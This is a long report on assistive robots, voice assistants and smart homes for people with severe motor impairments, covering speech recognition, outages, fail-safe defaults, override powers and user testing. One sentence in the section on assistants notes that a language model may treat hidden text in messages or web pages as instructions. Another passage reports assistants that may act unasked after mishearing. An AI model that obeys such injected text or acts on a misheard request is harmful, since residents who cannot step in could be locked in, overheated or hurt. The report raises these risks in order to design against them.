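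Four of the eight recognisers were language models that also accept sound. They did no better than ordinary recognisers on severe dysarthria, although they could in principle use context to fill in unclear words. One, GPT-4o, sometimes switched to a language other than the speaker's. Instructing it to transcribe word for word reduced this problem and lowered its error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%. Newer models may do better, but the speakers wore head-mounted microphones, which pick up speech more clearly than a smart speaker across a bedroom.

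Training speech recognisers on impaired speech can greatly reduce their errors. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on over 400 hours of recordings from more than 500 people with speech disabilities. The winning recogniser had a word error rate of 8.11% on new speakers, compared with 17.82% for a widely used recogniser without the extra training. Its average error rate for speakers with ALS was about 5%. Roughly three quarters of the recordings came from people with Parkinson's disease, whose speech is often quiet and breathy, so the results may not apply to someone with severe cerebral palsy.

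The share of commands that fail can differ from the word error rate. If errors occurred independently in each word, an assistant would recognize all four words of "unlock the front door" 92% of the time at a word error rate of 2%, 71% at 8.11%, and less than 6% at rates above 51%. Real assistants should do better, because they need only the important words and can choose from a short list of commands.

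But a single wrong word can matter more than several. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, one system transcribed "how do you spell exercise" as "how do you feel exercise" and another as "how to spell exercise". The first has fewer errors, but only the second keeps the meaning. In a smart home, mistaking "lock" for "unlock" is one error that reverses the command.

Some people avoid the problem by having a device speak for them. Vinayana Khurana, a writer with cerebral palsy whom Amazon also describes, gives Alexa commands through a text-to-speech app on her phone. A person could operate a similar app with a switch or an eye tracker. The synthetic voice is clear, but the setup depends on the phone's battery. A switch wired to the door requires no speech, so it works even when the resident is hoarse or too tired to speak.

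### Assistants built on language models

Simple voice assistants match a request against fixed patterns and do nothing if no pattern fits. An assistant built on a language model can act on a loosely worded or partly garbled request, which helps people whose speech is unclear. But if it mishears a request, it may take the wrong action instead of doing nothing.

These assistants can also ignore what users have told them about their bodies. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of disabled people who use conversational AI, five participants described assistants that overlooked a physical limitation they had already stated. One participant's saved instructions mention a wheelchair and an eye tracker, yet the assistant advised them not to "stand up too quickly". In a smart home, the same mistake could leave a resident stuck if, for example, the lock stops responding and the assistant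 tells them to hold down a reset button they cannot reach.

There is little evidence yet on how often home assistants act without a request, but they could mistake a remark for one. A resident who says the room is stuffy may want the window open, or may be chatting to a visitor. Designers can decide which actions need confirmation by asking how much harm a mistake would do and whether this resident could undo it. Switching on a lamp needs no confirmation, but unlocking a door, moving a bed or heating a room beyond its usual range does. Fixed rules outside the language model should enforce this, as they do in the VoiceGuard robot arm. Cancelling an action should never need confirmation, and it should also work through a switch, because the assistant may have started the action after mishearing the resident.

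Commands can also come from someone other than the resident. A voice on television can trigger a smart speaker, and a stolen password can give a stranger the same control as the resident. A language model that reads messages or web pages may treat text hidden in them as instructions. A former caregiver who still has access is a more ordinary risk.

A spoken PIN offers weak protection because anyone nearby can hear it, and speech recognition may fail for a resident with dysarthria. If the resident can use a switch, requiring a switch press before the door unlocks is safer.

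### When the cloud fails

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which provides computing to much of the internet, disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. It began at around 3 a.m. on the US East Coast (404 Media, *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*), and Amazon reported that everything was working normally again just after 6 p.m. (Engadget, *Amazon's AWS outage on October 20 knocked services like Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite*). In an explanation quoted by InfoQ (2025), Amazon attributed the fault to a hidden timing error in the software that manages internet addresses for one of its databases. Other programs could then no longer find the database.

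Ring and Blink cameras and most other smart home devices stopped working during Amazon's global outage, according to Wallace, Eadicicco and Maruf in *Amazon’s global outage exposes major vulnerabilities to American life*. Some Alexa users wrote that they "had to turn the lights off manually" (TechRadar, 2025). A resident who cannot reach the switch would have had to sleep with the lights on or call someone.

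Eight Sleep's beds failed more dangerously. Some customers found the heating turned all the way up, and others were stuck in a sitting position, 404 Media reports. One woman unplugged hers. The bed's own temperature buttons also needed an internet connection, according to Tom's Guide's *5 surprising victims of the AWS outage*. Eight Sleep introduced a "Backup Mode" two days later, which suggests that the beds had not needed to depend so heavily on the cloud.

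For someone with a high spinal cord injury, the same failure could be a medical emergency. Many people with such injuries overheat easily because they cannot sweat normally, and they may not feel a surface burning their skin. Sitting in one position for 15 hours could also cause a pressure injury.

First-hand accounts of that day from disabled people are hard to find, so it is unclear whether anything like this happened. Disability Lens Digest's *The Hidden Risk in the Cloud* (2025) argues that the outage affected disabled people more severely but gives no individual cases.

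Similar failures have happened before and since. During an AWS outage in December 2021, several Ring users could not get into their homes without the phone app, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). Younker (2026) reported in *Amazon Alexa was down* that Alexa lost its connection to Ring's security products in July 2026. A service could have a 15-hour outage like the one in October 2025 every year and still be available 99.8% of the time.

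During the 2025 outage, a reader commenting on ISPreview (2025) called for smart devices to be "local-first, internet-second". In such a home, a small computer recognises a few dozen essential commands and sends them directly to the devices, while the cloud handles everything else. The local computer can also crash, so the most important devices still need a wired switch that bypasses it.

### Power cuts

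Local control does not help if the electricity fails. A power cut can stop the router, the hub, the door motor, the hoist and the pump that keeps an air mattress inflated. In Britain, people who depend on electricity for medical reasons can join a Priority Services Register, which entitles them to extra support and advance notice of planned cuts but does not guarantee an uninterrupted supply.

A battery helps some devices much more than others. The figures below are for a 100 watt-hour battery, which has about the capacity of a large laptop battery. They use rough values for each device and ignore losses.

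| Device | Power it needs | What the battery provides |
|---|---|---|
| Door lock | 10 watts for 5 seconds | 7,200 movements |
| Adjustable bed | 200 watts for 30 seconds | 60 movements |
| Router or mattress pump | 10 watts continuously | 10 hours |
| Controls and pump of a gas boiler | 100 watts continuously | 1 hour |
| Electric heater | 1,000 watts continuously | 6 minutes |

A modest battery can keep the lock and the bed under the resident's control for a whole day. Heating a room takes far more energy, so a resident who cannot put on a coat or fetch a blanket needs someone who will come when the temperature drops.

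### What each device should do when it loses contact

A device that no longer receives commands can stay as it is, move to a preset position or carry on by itself. The best default depends on what could hurt the resident while they wait.

| Device | Default when contact is lost |
|---|---|
| Door lock | Stay locked, but respond to a wired switch inside and to a caregiver's key or code outside |
| Heating | Keep the room at a preset temperature, with a separate upper limit |
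| Adjustable bed | Stop moving and hold its position, but respond to a wired switch |
| Window | Stay as it is, then open or close slowly if the room gets too hot or too cold |
| Call for help | Treat the loss of contact as an alarm |

A heater that "carries on as before" by repeating its last command will heat the room indefinitely if that command was "on". It should instead keep to its last target temperature, so that it switches off once the room is warm enough. A separate cut-out should turn the heater off at an upper temperature limit in case the thermostat fails.

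An adjustable bed has no position that is safe for everyone. Lying flat can make it hard for a person with ALS to breathe, while sitting up for hours puts constant pressure on the base of the spine. Moving to a preset position could also trap an arm that the resident cannot feel. The bed should stay still at first, but the system should alert someone well before the resident's next turn is due, because caregivers usually turn people at high risk of pressure injuries every few hours.

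Leaving a window open lets in cold air and, on the ground floor, may make a burglary easier, but keeping it closed in a heatwave can be dangerous for someone who cannot sweat. A thermometer in the room can control the window without the internet, but the motor needs a low force limit in case the resident's hand is on the sill.

### Fire and intruders

The door lock is the hardest case, because the resident may need it to open in a fire and stay locked at other times. Engineers call an electric lock fail-safe if it unlocks when it loses power and fail-secure if it stays locked. Fail-safe locks help people escape from public buildings. In a private home, a burglar could open one by cutting the power, and the resident could not lock it again. Ordinary front doors avoid this conflict with an inside handle that always works, but a resident who cannot turn the handle needs another solution.

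Fires are much rarer than lost connections. Suppose a lock loses its connection 20 times a year, while a serious fire happens in any one home once in 1,000 years. A lock that opened whenever it lost its connection would open 20,000 times without a fire for each time it opened during one. Linking the lock to a smoke alarm, with a local connection and batteries, is far better. False alarms, such as those from burnt toast, would still unlock the door occasionally, so the door should lock again once the alarm clears.

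How much an unlocked door helps also depends on the resident. A person who drives their own wheelchair can leave only if the door opens by itself, so they need a motorised door with a battery. A person in bed cannot leave without help, so they need rescuers to get in quickly. A key safe by the door can let rescuers in even if the door is locked, provided the alarm centre has the code and passes it to the fire service.

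An interior fire door that closes automatically keeps smoke out of the bedroom, but it also shuts in a resident who cannot pull it open. If the resident could otherwise escape alone, the door needs a motor to reopen it. If not, the plan has to be for the resident to stay behind the door until help arrives.

### Calling for help

All these defaults depend on the resident being able to reach another person if the wait becomes too long. Amazon reports that a woman named Janet slipped from her office chair and shattered her thigh bone. She was not wearing her alarm pendant, her phone was out of reach and no neighbours heard her scream. She asked Alexa to call her building's front desk, and the staff called an ambulance.

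Another customer, Eric, who is quadriplegic, was in bed when he heard his caregiver coughing elsewhere in the house. She did not answer when he called to her. He had his laptop with him and could use it to call his mother, according to Amazon. Residents would usually call their caregiver first, so they also need a way to get help for the caregiver.

Companies choose such stories to promote their products, but these two show the value of having a second way to get help. A smart speaker should not be the only way. Maxwell, in *Smart speakers and voice assistants with arthritis and frailty (UK)*, warns that a speaker does not replace the emergency number or a community alarm, which connects the user to a staffed centre.

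Phone networks fail too, as three outages in Australia show:

- In November 2023, about 2,700 emergency calls failed during an outage at the phone company Optus, which had first put the number at 228. A fault had stopped other networks from picking up the calls, according to Davis (2024), in *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability*.
- In September 2025, an error during an Optus upgrade prevented 605 people from reaching the emergency services over about 15 hours. The Daily Aus' *Optus faces inquiry on Triple Zero outage linked to deaths* connects three deaths to the failure. Optus had at first reported only 10 affected calls.
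- In July 2026, a software defect in the timekeeping systems of another company, Telstra, caused a nationwide outage, according to IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Leaves Triple‑Zero Callers Stranded As PM Labels Failure 'Deeply Concerning'* (2026). More than 600 emergency calls failed. Telstra then carried out 639 welfare checks and found seven callers who needed help, as The Daily Aus' *Telstra faces Senate inquiry after major outage last week* reports.

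Welfare checks can find only people whose failed calls left a record. If a resident's smart speaker could not get online, the phone company would have no record of the attempt. The two routes to help should therefore share as little equipment as possible. For example, one alarm could use broadband and the other a mobile network run by a different company. Each would have its own battery and a trigger that suits the resident's access method.

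The alarm centre can also monitor regular messages from the home. If they stop, staff call the resident and then send a neighbour. Broadband often drops out briefly, so a centre that reacted within a minute would often send neighbours unnecessarily. How long it can wait depends on the resident. Many people can safely go without help for an hour or more, but someone who depends on a ventilator cannot. A regional power cut could stop the messages from thousands of homes at once, so the centre also needs to decide in advance whom to check first.

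Landlines are no longer a reliable backup in Britain, because phone companies are moving them to broadband, which stops working in a power cut unless the home has a battery. Ofcom, the communications regulator, expects companies to offer customers who depend on a landline a way to call the emergency services for at least an hour during a cut. That is long enough to report a fire, but a resident whose bed or heating fails in the third hour would need a larger battery or another way to call for help.

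### What the standards cover

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment* (2025) covers robots for "active assisted living" (AAL), meaning technology that helps people live independently. It has clauses on accessibility, reliability, emergency alarms, management of the connected home and how independent the person receiving care is. But it does not cover safety requirements, and it excludes robots used for medical purposes. A manufacturer therefore needs another source for what a device must do to keep its user safe when it loses contact.

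The European standard for the security of consumer smart devices, ETSI EN 303 645, recommends, but does not require, that devices keep working locally when the network fails and recover cleanly after a power cut. A manufacturer could follow this recommendation by fitting a button that works offline, which would not help a resident who cannot press it.

In July 2025, Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers published *Automating the Home*, a report on robots and smart assistants that support people at home. It found no clear UK framework for regulating home care robots, according to Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective*. It called for a dedicated regulator and for legally enforced safety standards modelled on ISO 13482, the personal care robot standard. Its examples of risk are tripping, entanglement and unintended contact,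 which all come from moving machines. Residents who cannot open a door by hand also need protection when an automated door fails to open.

Sheffield Hallam University's *New IMechE report calls for robust regulation of home care robots* (2025) reports that the Institution of Mechanical Engineers also wants measures to prevent over-reliance on robots. Such measures make sense for people who can do a task by hand and might lose the ability. People who cannot do it by hand have to rely on the system, so rules for them would need to require a second way of operating each essential device.

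## Dependence and loss of control as disabled people describe them

Jonathan Ko had little control over his meals long before a robot fed him. When he first moved to Washington state, he had no full-time care and did not always know whether he would get a meal, he recalls in an interview in *People with motor impairments help develop robotic feeding assistant* (Sadiq, 2025). Henry Evans writes in Hello Robot's *Robots for Humanity* that he had to "bother my caregivers" whenever he wanted something moved or an itch scratched. Both men judge a robot against the help they already have. A robot that sometimes fails may still give them more control than a caregiver who comes late, but even a perfectly reliable robot may give them less if someone else decides when it runs.

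### Disabled people as researchers

Only about half of user studies of physically assistive robots include people with the relevant disabilities, according to *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024). Many of those studies ask disabled people to try a robot that engineers have already built. At that stage the team can still change a speed or a button, but changing the basic design is expensive.

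In disability-led research, disabled people make or share the decisions from the start. They help to choose the questions, design the technology, interpret the results and write the paper. Tyler Schrenk did much of this for Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts*. The team wanted to know how a feeding robot should behave when its user eats with other people, and proceeded in four steps:

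1. Schrenk helped to design nine one-minute videos of a robot at social meals. Some showed mistakes, such as a robot that took a yawn for a request for food.
2. The team recruited ten people who needed help to eat, mainly through his contacts.
3. He led the interviews over video calls while the academics took notes and joined the discussion.
4. Two academics sorted more than 500 statements into themes. They met ten times to compare their work, and he attended five of those meetings to help settle disagreements.

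Schrenk talked with the participants about experiences the academics had never had, and the team believes this made people more open. When Schrenk was ill or had trouble with his health insurance, the academics paused their work too. The participants wanted access to an emergency stop, and one wanted a backup safety mechanism because "if this messes up I can get impaled".

He spent about an hour a week on the project, while the analysis alone took the team more than 70 hours, so "shared" describes this study better than "led", although he did lead the interviews. His influence was still large. Participants had complained that they already had too many devices around their heads, and Schrenk suggested controlling the robot through a web app so that people could use the access methods they already had. The team mounted the arm on a bedside table as well as on a wheelchair to meet Ko's needs.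 If they had instead run a trial of a finished wheelchair-mounted robot, they would have excluded people who eat in bed or discovered the problem too late.

Evans's role has varied between projects. When Padmanabha and colleagues tested their head-worn controller in his home, he suggested using it to move a computer cursor, and his feedback led them to change the clicking patterns twice in a week. He was the study's only participant but not an author. He and his wife Jane, his main caregiver, co-wrote another home study, *Robots for Humanity*, with Ranganeni, Nguyen and six others. Authors can correct how a paper describes their lives and argue for including a failure that the engineers consider minor.

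The few people who work closely with researchers on a robot may not be typical users. The long-term partners in all three projects that Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues discuss were technology enthusiasts, who may forgive faults that would make others give up. But they also used the robots long enough for the novelty to wear off, and noticed things a short trial would miss, such as a voice that is weaker on some days. The researchers recommend combining this work with shorter studies of many people.

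### Independence as deciding

The United Nations' *General comment no. 5 (2017) on living independently* defines independence as having choice and control over one's own life. Many engineers instead measure it by how much a person can do without help. Someone who decides what to eat and when, and has an assistant cook it, is living independently by the UN definition. That definition also fits what Ko valued about the feeding robot. Caregivers sometimes fed him in ways he disliked, and he found it "weirdly empowering" to feed himself even if a meal took three times as long.

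This definition is weak because a person who is free to make a decision may still be unable to carry it out. When Ko first moved to Washington, he could decide what to have for dinner, but he could not eat until someone came. Who does a task can also matter. Asked about help with using the toilet, Ko said that people would "rather do it ourselves", without a robot or a caregiver.

Defenders of the definition can reply that control must include a dependable way to carry out a decision, and that privacy can be part of what a person chooses. Doing a task unaided is then one way to have control, and it matters more for some tasks than for others. This sets a strict test for an override, because a user who decides to stop a machine but has to persuade a caregiver to press the button does not control it.

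### Interdependence

In *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (2018), Bennett, Brady and Branham proposed interdependence as a complement to independence. They argued that people often create access together, and that others tend to overlook how much disabled people contribute. The concept comes from disability studies and activism, according to the review *Rethinking Interdependence in HCI*.

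Evans can send the Stretch robot to the kitchen for a snack, but only if someone has set it up. If a robot does not make caregivers' lives easier in the long run, he writes, "they simply won't set it up". Ko likewise expected that if the robot took too long to prepare, his caregivers would offer to feed him themselves, which he thought would be reasonable. *Developing Accessible Teleoperation Interfaces for Assistive Robots with Stakeholders* (Ranganeni, 2024) describes Evans also using the robot to help others, by towing a meal cart and handing his wife the jam.

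In the dining interviews, participants did not want a robot to replace their caregivers. One was happy for his mother to cut the steak if the robot then fed it to him. A team that counts only the bites a robot delivers would overlook the mother's part in the meal. Bennett, Rosner and Taylor similarly complain in *The Care Work of Access* that work on AI and assistive technology often puts completing the task first.

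Critics could object that "interdependence" makes a very unequal relationship sound mutual, since only the caregiver can leave the room when the other person is confined to bed. A government could also use the word to justify relying on unpaid relatives when it should be paying for equipment. Many people also want less company rather than better teamwork. In research summarised in Griffith University's *Assistive technology in the home is choice and control*, disabled people valued spending time alone and said that needing less care made their relationships with family and friends more equal.

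Bennett and her co-authors can answer that they meant to complement independence, and that ignoring a dependency does not remove it. Even a person who is alone with a robot for the afternoon relies on whoever charged its battery and placed the stop switch. Designers can list these tasks and ask who might stop doing them and what the user could do then. For example, if a caregiver forgets to plug in the robot, it should warn the user while someone is still there to plug it in.

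### From a caregiver to a company

Schrenk's doctors expected him always to need a caregiver's help to cough. According to New Mobility's *Tyler Schrenk Invented His Way to Independence*, he managed without one by using a cough machine, a cheap smart outlet and an Amazon Echo speaker. The machine's own switch stayed on, so he could start or stop it by telling the Echo to turn the outlet on or off. He had mounted the face mask where he could drive his wheelchair up to it.

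The arrangement freed him from waiting for a person but made his coughing depend on an internet service. In an outage like the one in October 2025, a person using it might be unable to start the machine. If the connection failed while the machine was running, they could not switch it off by voice, but they could still drive their wheelchair away from the mask because it is not strapped on.

Evans has a harder problem with the percussion vest he wears, which shakes his chest to loosen mucus. He cannot move away from it, so he uses the Stretch robot with a custom tool to push the off button. This works only if the robot is charged, connected and within reach of the button.

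Relying on a company can still be much better than relying on a person. A robot does not get impatient, and Evans does not have to feel that he is bothering it. People without disabilities also depend on companies for electricity, water and phones, but when a company fails them, they can usually improvise with their hands and often buy a rival product the same day. A person whose wheelchair, seating and switches were fitted to their body over several months cannot replace them that quickly.

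People who depend on a machine can also lose the ability to manage without it. In *Depending on Independence*, a disabled researcher describes how a device for moving between wheelchair and bed gradually eroded a physical skill that had taken great effort to learn. The same researcher's smart thermostats failed in winter, which could have been dangerous. A user who wants to keep a skill like moving between wheelchair and bed needs to practise it while the machine still works. People like Ko have no such skill to fall back on, so their backup has to be another device or another person.

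### When equipment breaks or support ends

Wheelchairs provide the best evidence on breakdowns because so many people use them all day. In surveys of American wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries, about half or more reported needing a repair within six months. Some had been stranded, been injured or missed medical appointments as a result. If half of all users needed a repair in any six months, independently of earlier periods, about 94% would need at least one within two years, so it makes sense for wheelchair users to plan for breakdowns as normal events. These surveys concern conventional chairs, and a chair with AI has the same motors and batteries plus sensors and software that can also fail.

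Robots are probably less dependable. UW CREATE (2024), a University of Washington research centre, describes assistive robots as "prone to shutting down". For *A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems*, Bhattacharjee, Cabrera and colleagues consulted five people who needed help with eating, five caregivers and 15 experts. One expert warned that a feeding robot under repair could leave the people who depended on it stranded. The team concluded that robots should be able to detect and correct their own failures. That helps when a program freezes, but if a motor breaks, the user needs a technician, a spare part and someone to feed them in the meantime.

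A working machine can also lose its manufacturer's support, after which it keeps working until a part wears out. Nanavati and colleagues report that the commercial feeding robots of the past two decades improved their users' wellbeing, but that companies have discontinued all of them except Obi and Neater Eater. One reason may be that the robots moved in fixed ways, which made them drop food and strained users' necks.

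The best-known dispute over a repair concerns Michael Straight, a former jockey who is paralysed from the waist down. He paid nearly $100,000 for a ReWalk exoskeleton and training, and had used the exoskeleton for about ten years. In 2024, 404 Media reported that a battery problem in the watch that controls the exoskeleton had stopped him from using it, and that the manufacturer had told him it no longer serviced machines more than five years old. The manufacturer arranged a repair after his story attracted publicity.

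A manufacturer has a serious argument for ending support, because old joints and batteries wear out and a company that repairs the watch may share the blame if a worn leg motor later fails and the wearer falls. It could instead inspect the whole machine and refuse the repair only if it found a dangerous part. It could also tell customers before they buy how long it will provide repairs, and publish what an independent technician would need after that date. The Washington team has released its feeding robot's software and custom hardware designs, so another engineer could maintain a copy, though few users could do that themselves.

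Such measures would not help someone whose machine stops today. Before a person relies on a machine for eating, moving or breathing, their care plan needs to state who will come if it fails, how quickly, and what the person will use instead. According to Griffith University's summary, some disabled people distrusted suppliers and installers who promised more than they delivered, so the user should see this backup plan work at least once.

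### Other people as the backup

Evans and his caregivers have tested robots at home for about 15 years. When they get a new one, they first ask where the emergency stop is and how to activate it, he says in IEEE Spectrum's *Hello Robot Sets the Standard for Practical, Safe Home Robots* (2026). The stop "gets used surprisingly often". One reason is that a head-worn controller can misread its user's movements. In the study by Padmanabha and colleagues, the robot sometimes moved because Evans had a spasm or looked around the room. When his legs shook involuntarily in the wheelchair, his head shook too, and the controller's direction reading drifted. He could not detect the drift until the robot moved the wrong way.

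How much a helper can do depends on how quickly they can act. Suppose a fork is 30 centimetres from a user's face and moving towards it at 10 centimetres a second, so that it arrives in three seconds. The reaction times below are rough assumptions:

| Who could stop the fork | Time to stop it | Distance the fork could travel |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver watching, with a hand on the button | 1 second | 10 cm |
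| Remote operator already watching the video | 2 seconds | 20 cm |
| Caregiver in the room, doing something else | 5 seconds | 50 cm |
| Caregiver in the next room | 20 seconds | 2 metres |
| Remote operator who first has to answer an alert | 30 seconds | 3 metres |

Only the first two could prevent the contact. The others could free the user afterwards, which still matters if the arm is pressing on them. One of Ko's goals was to eat while his caregiver did other work, and at one meal she did the laundry. A caregiver who is busy elsewhere could not act in time, so Ko would depend on his own stop switch and the robot's force limits. The switch he describes in the radio interview was mounted beside his head, where he could hit it himself.

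Remote operators can cover hours when no caregiver is present. Jane Evans's personal trainer has coached her exercises at home by operating Stretch from elsewhere. An operator who does this as a job would probably serve several homes. If one operator covers 20 homes and each needs their full attention 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes a day, there is about a 17% chance that the operator is already busy with another home when a user needs help. At 5%, the chance is about 62%. An internet failure could also cut the operator off from all 20 homes at once. A remote operator can therefore help after a robot has safely stopped, but the user's immediate safety should not depend on the operator.

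These limits matter for robots that companies are about to try in homes. Hello Robot designed the $29,950 Stretch 4 for pilot projects with people who have severe mobility impairments, but the company's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* says the robot is for researchers in controlled indoor environments and lacks the certification required for consumer home use. A pilot project can provide trained supervision, but the organisers need to specify which people in the table will provide it and at what hours.

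### When the helper has the power

Anyone who can disable an assistive device can use that ability to restrict the person who depends on it. Disabled people have reported that partners and caregivers disabled their powered wheelchair, removed its battery or moved the chair out of reach to keep them from leaving. The problem is familiar enough that the Abuse Assessment Screen–Disability, a screening questionnaire for disabled women, asks whether anyone has prevented them from using a wheelchair, respirator or other assistive device.

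New controls could make such abuse easier to commit and harder to detect. An attendant control, a second joystick or set of buttons usually behind the seat, lets a companion drive a powered wheelchair, and on many chairs it can override the occupant's joystick. A caregiver who locks the chair from a phone could blame a software fault, whereas removing the battery leaves evidence. A remote operator may be able to watch the user through the robot's cameras, including while the user washes or dresses.

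Control can be unwelcome without being abusive. Schrenk described his father "shoving half a chicken down my throat" one day and a nurse cutting tiny pieces the next. In the radio interview, Nanavati said that some people put up with a caregiver who feeds them too fast because it feels easier than continuing to object. Someone who finds it hard to say "slower" to a caregiver may find it even harder to say "you may no longer stop my wheelchair", especially if the same caregiver has to get them out of bed the next morning.

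### Who should hold the override

Stopping a machine, keeping it stopped, moving it and watching through it are separate powers, and designers can give them to different people.

Anyone nearby should be able to stop a machine that is about to hurt someone, without needing a password. A visitor who sees a robot arm pressing on a user's neck has no time to ask for one. The user should not be able to disable this emergency stop, because they may be unconscious when it is needed, and a wheelchair or mobile robot can also injure other people.

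Keeping a machine stopped for longer can trap a person, so it needs more justification than a brief stop. After a few minutes, the user should be able to cancel a stop that a helper has ordered, unless the helper can point to a specific danger. A stopped wheelchair should still let its occupant make a call and change the angle of the seat, if those functions are safe. The machine should record who stopped it and for how long, in a log that the user can read and the helper cannot delete.

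A remote operator should need the user's agreement each time they move the robot or watch the user, except to help someone who is trapped or cannot respond. The same should apply to restarting a machine near the user's body. A light or sound should show when someone is watching. Users who cannot answer quickly could set standing permissions, for example allowing a particular operator to move the robot away from them but never towards them.

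The user should choose who holds the last three powers and be able to withdraw them in private. This is difficult if the caregiver who set up the robot also knows its password. A trusted person outside the home, such as a friend or an independent advocate, could hold a second account and help the user remove the caregiver's access. This person could misuse the account too, so it should only allow changes to the list of helpers.

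Some users will want to refuse a backup person altogether. Adults without disabilities take risks at home every day, and control over one's own life includes taking some of them. An informed user should be able to refuse human supervision when the remaining risk falls mainly on them, even if a care company thinks it irresponsible to leave them alone with a machine that might hurt them. The company can still refuse to supply a machine that is too dangerous to use alone, but it should not present constant supervision as the user's choice if the only alternative is going without food or movement.

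### Whose accounts are missing

Much of the detailed evidence comes from a few people. Evans, Schrenk and Ko are all men in the United States who are interested in technology and had access to research teams. Only two of the ten people in the dining interviews were women, and the team interviewed no caregivers. Kameswaran, Robinson and colleagues (2024), who studied how people with visual impairments in India get around indoors, write in *Help and The Social Construction of Access* that research on interdependence has also come mostly from richer countries. Someone with unreliable electricity and several relatives at home might choose a different backup from someone who lives alone in Seattle.

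People who cannot speak are especially easy to leave out. Evans types about 15 words a minute, compared with a typical speaking rate of 150. He also uses a letterboard, spelling out words by looking at the letters or pointing a laser at them. The two students who lived in his home for the week-long study learned to communicate with him this way, Carnegie Mellon University reports, but few researchers spend that much time with a participant.

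Research tools can exclude people too. Kashyap and colleagues built a voice-based tool that six disabled people used to create pictures of the robots they would like to eat with in a restaurant. The participants didn't have to draw by hand, but a person who cannot speak would have needed another way to use the tool. In the dining interviews, a parent sometimes clarified what a participant with cerebral palsy had said.

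A relative's help may be the only practical way to interview someone, but the person may not be able to answer freely when asked whether that relative ever switches off their wheelchair. Researchers can send the questions in advance, allow several sessions and bring in a communication assistant from outside the household. Someone who can only look up for "yes" and down for "no" can still tell researchers in private whether anyone has stopped their machine against their will.

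## Testing with and for people who cannot step in

A developer can finish an assistive robot without a disabled person ever using it. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) reviewed 87 papers on robots that physically help disabled or older people. Every paper included a user study, but half had no disabled participants. Only 14 papers included an early study that shaped the design, and nearly all of those studies involved disabled people. Most evaluations of a nearly finished robot, or of one of its parts, involved only non-disabled people. Just 12 papers tested a whole robot in the setting where people would use it.

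Some researchers had non-disabled volunteers imitate a disability by wearing a blindfold or a brace, or by falling on purpose. Nanavati and colleagues warn against generalising from such tests. The problem is worst when testing safety, because even a volunteer who has agreed to keep still will flinch when a fork comes too close to their eye. The researchers may then record the meal as safe, even though it would have injured someone who could not flinch.

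Research on robotic wheelchairs has the same weakness. *User Involvement in Robotic Wheelchair Development* (Chavarria, Price Torrendell and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 papers from 2015 to 2025 that appeared to involve users, and found no verifiable involvement of disabled people in 27 of them. Some of these papers relied on able-bodied drivers, dummies or simulated data, and some counted adjustable settings as user involvement. The other 23 papers met the review's criteria. Counting them out of the 50 examined is fairer than the review's headline figure of 6%, which counts them out of all 399 search results, many of which were irrelevant.

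Of those 23 papers, 15 involved users only in evaluating the chair. There were usually 10 or 11 participants, and no paper gave a formal calculation for its sample size. Participants also tended to be very experienced, often with 16 years or more in a wheelchair, so their results may not apply to someone who was injured six months ago and is still learning to drive the chair.

Researchers have practical reasons for leaving disabled people out of their studies. Nanavati and colleagues, who compared three projects, point out that a participant may have to book a caregiver and an accessible vehicle and reschedule meals and medicines to reach a laboratory. In one project, researchers took a robot arm to a trade fair for assistive technology, where 24 people with motor impairments or related disabilities tried it in four days. In another, people drove a robot from home over the internet. A remote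 trial could show whether people can stop a robot with the equipment they already own, though it cannot show whether the robot is safe to touch.

### What a researcher on standby changes

At the campus meals with the Washington feeding robot, one researcher could shut down the software, a second ate with the participant and a third took notes. A trial like this can show whether people can operate the robot, whether their own stop signals work and how often something goes wrong. It shows much less about eating alone, because when a researcher steps in, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. An arm that a researcher stops 20 centimetres from a face might have stopped by itself at 10 centimetres or hit the face.

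A team can recover some of this lost information. If the robot records its position, speed and sensor readings, the team can later recreate the event with a dummy in the chair and let it run to the end. Researchers can also agree beforehand on how far a problem may develop before they intervene, and count every intervention as a failure of independent use, even if it lasted two seconds and nobody minded. All six campus meals would have failed by that measure.

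Participants may also behave differently when researchers are present. They may let the robot arm come closer than they would if they were alone, or hesitate to press stop because they don't want to spoil the study.

Park and colleagues spread the risk of testing their Georgia Tech robot over several groups. One of the developers used it to eat over a long period, and nine able-bodied people tried it in the laboratory. Henry Evans, who had helped to develop the system, used it at home. Eight disabled people who had played no part in its development tried it last. It is reasonable for developers to take the first risks, but they know what the robot is about to do, as Evans did to some extent, so the last group provides the best evidence of how the robot would work for a new customer.

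### Finding hazards with users

Before any trial, the team has to work out what could go wrong. Engineers often use hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), in which a group combines set guide words such as "more", "late" or "never" with each function of a system and discusses the result. The method is thorough, but the discussion is usually technical. Menon, Holthaus and colleagues (2024) argued that people should not have to learn engineers' vocabulary to raise an ethical concern.

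Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025), in *X-HAZOP*, therefore adapted the method for people without technical training. In the first part, a group writes a plain description or a short story about the robot and uses guide words to make it clearer. In the second part, called EHAZOP, a group reads that text and combines eight guide words with the robot's functions, its physical design and how much it does by itself. Each combination produces a "what if?" question about something the user would not expect. Applied to a feeding robot, the guide words might produce these questions:

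| Guide word | Question about a feeding robot |
|---|---|
| More | What if the robot starts the next bite without asking? |
| Less | What if it gives less warning than usual before it moves? |
| Early | What if the fork arrives before the user has swallowed? |
| Late | What if the arm stops two seconds after the stop signal? |
| Opposite | What if "move away" brings the fork closer? |
| Different | What if the robot approaches the caregiver's face instead? |
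| In addition | What if the camera also lets a relative watch the meal? |
| Never | What if the arm never responds to the stop signal? |

A user might answer the "late" question by saying that they start to choke within seconds, which an engineer might not know. The "in addition" question raises a hazard that no force sensor would detect.

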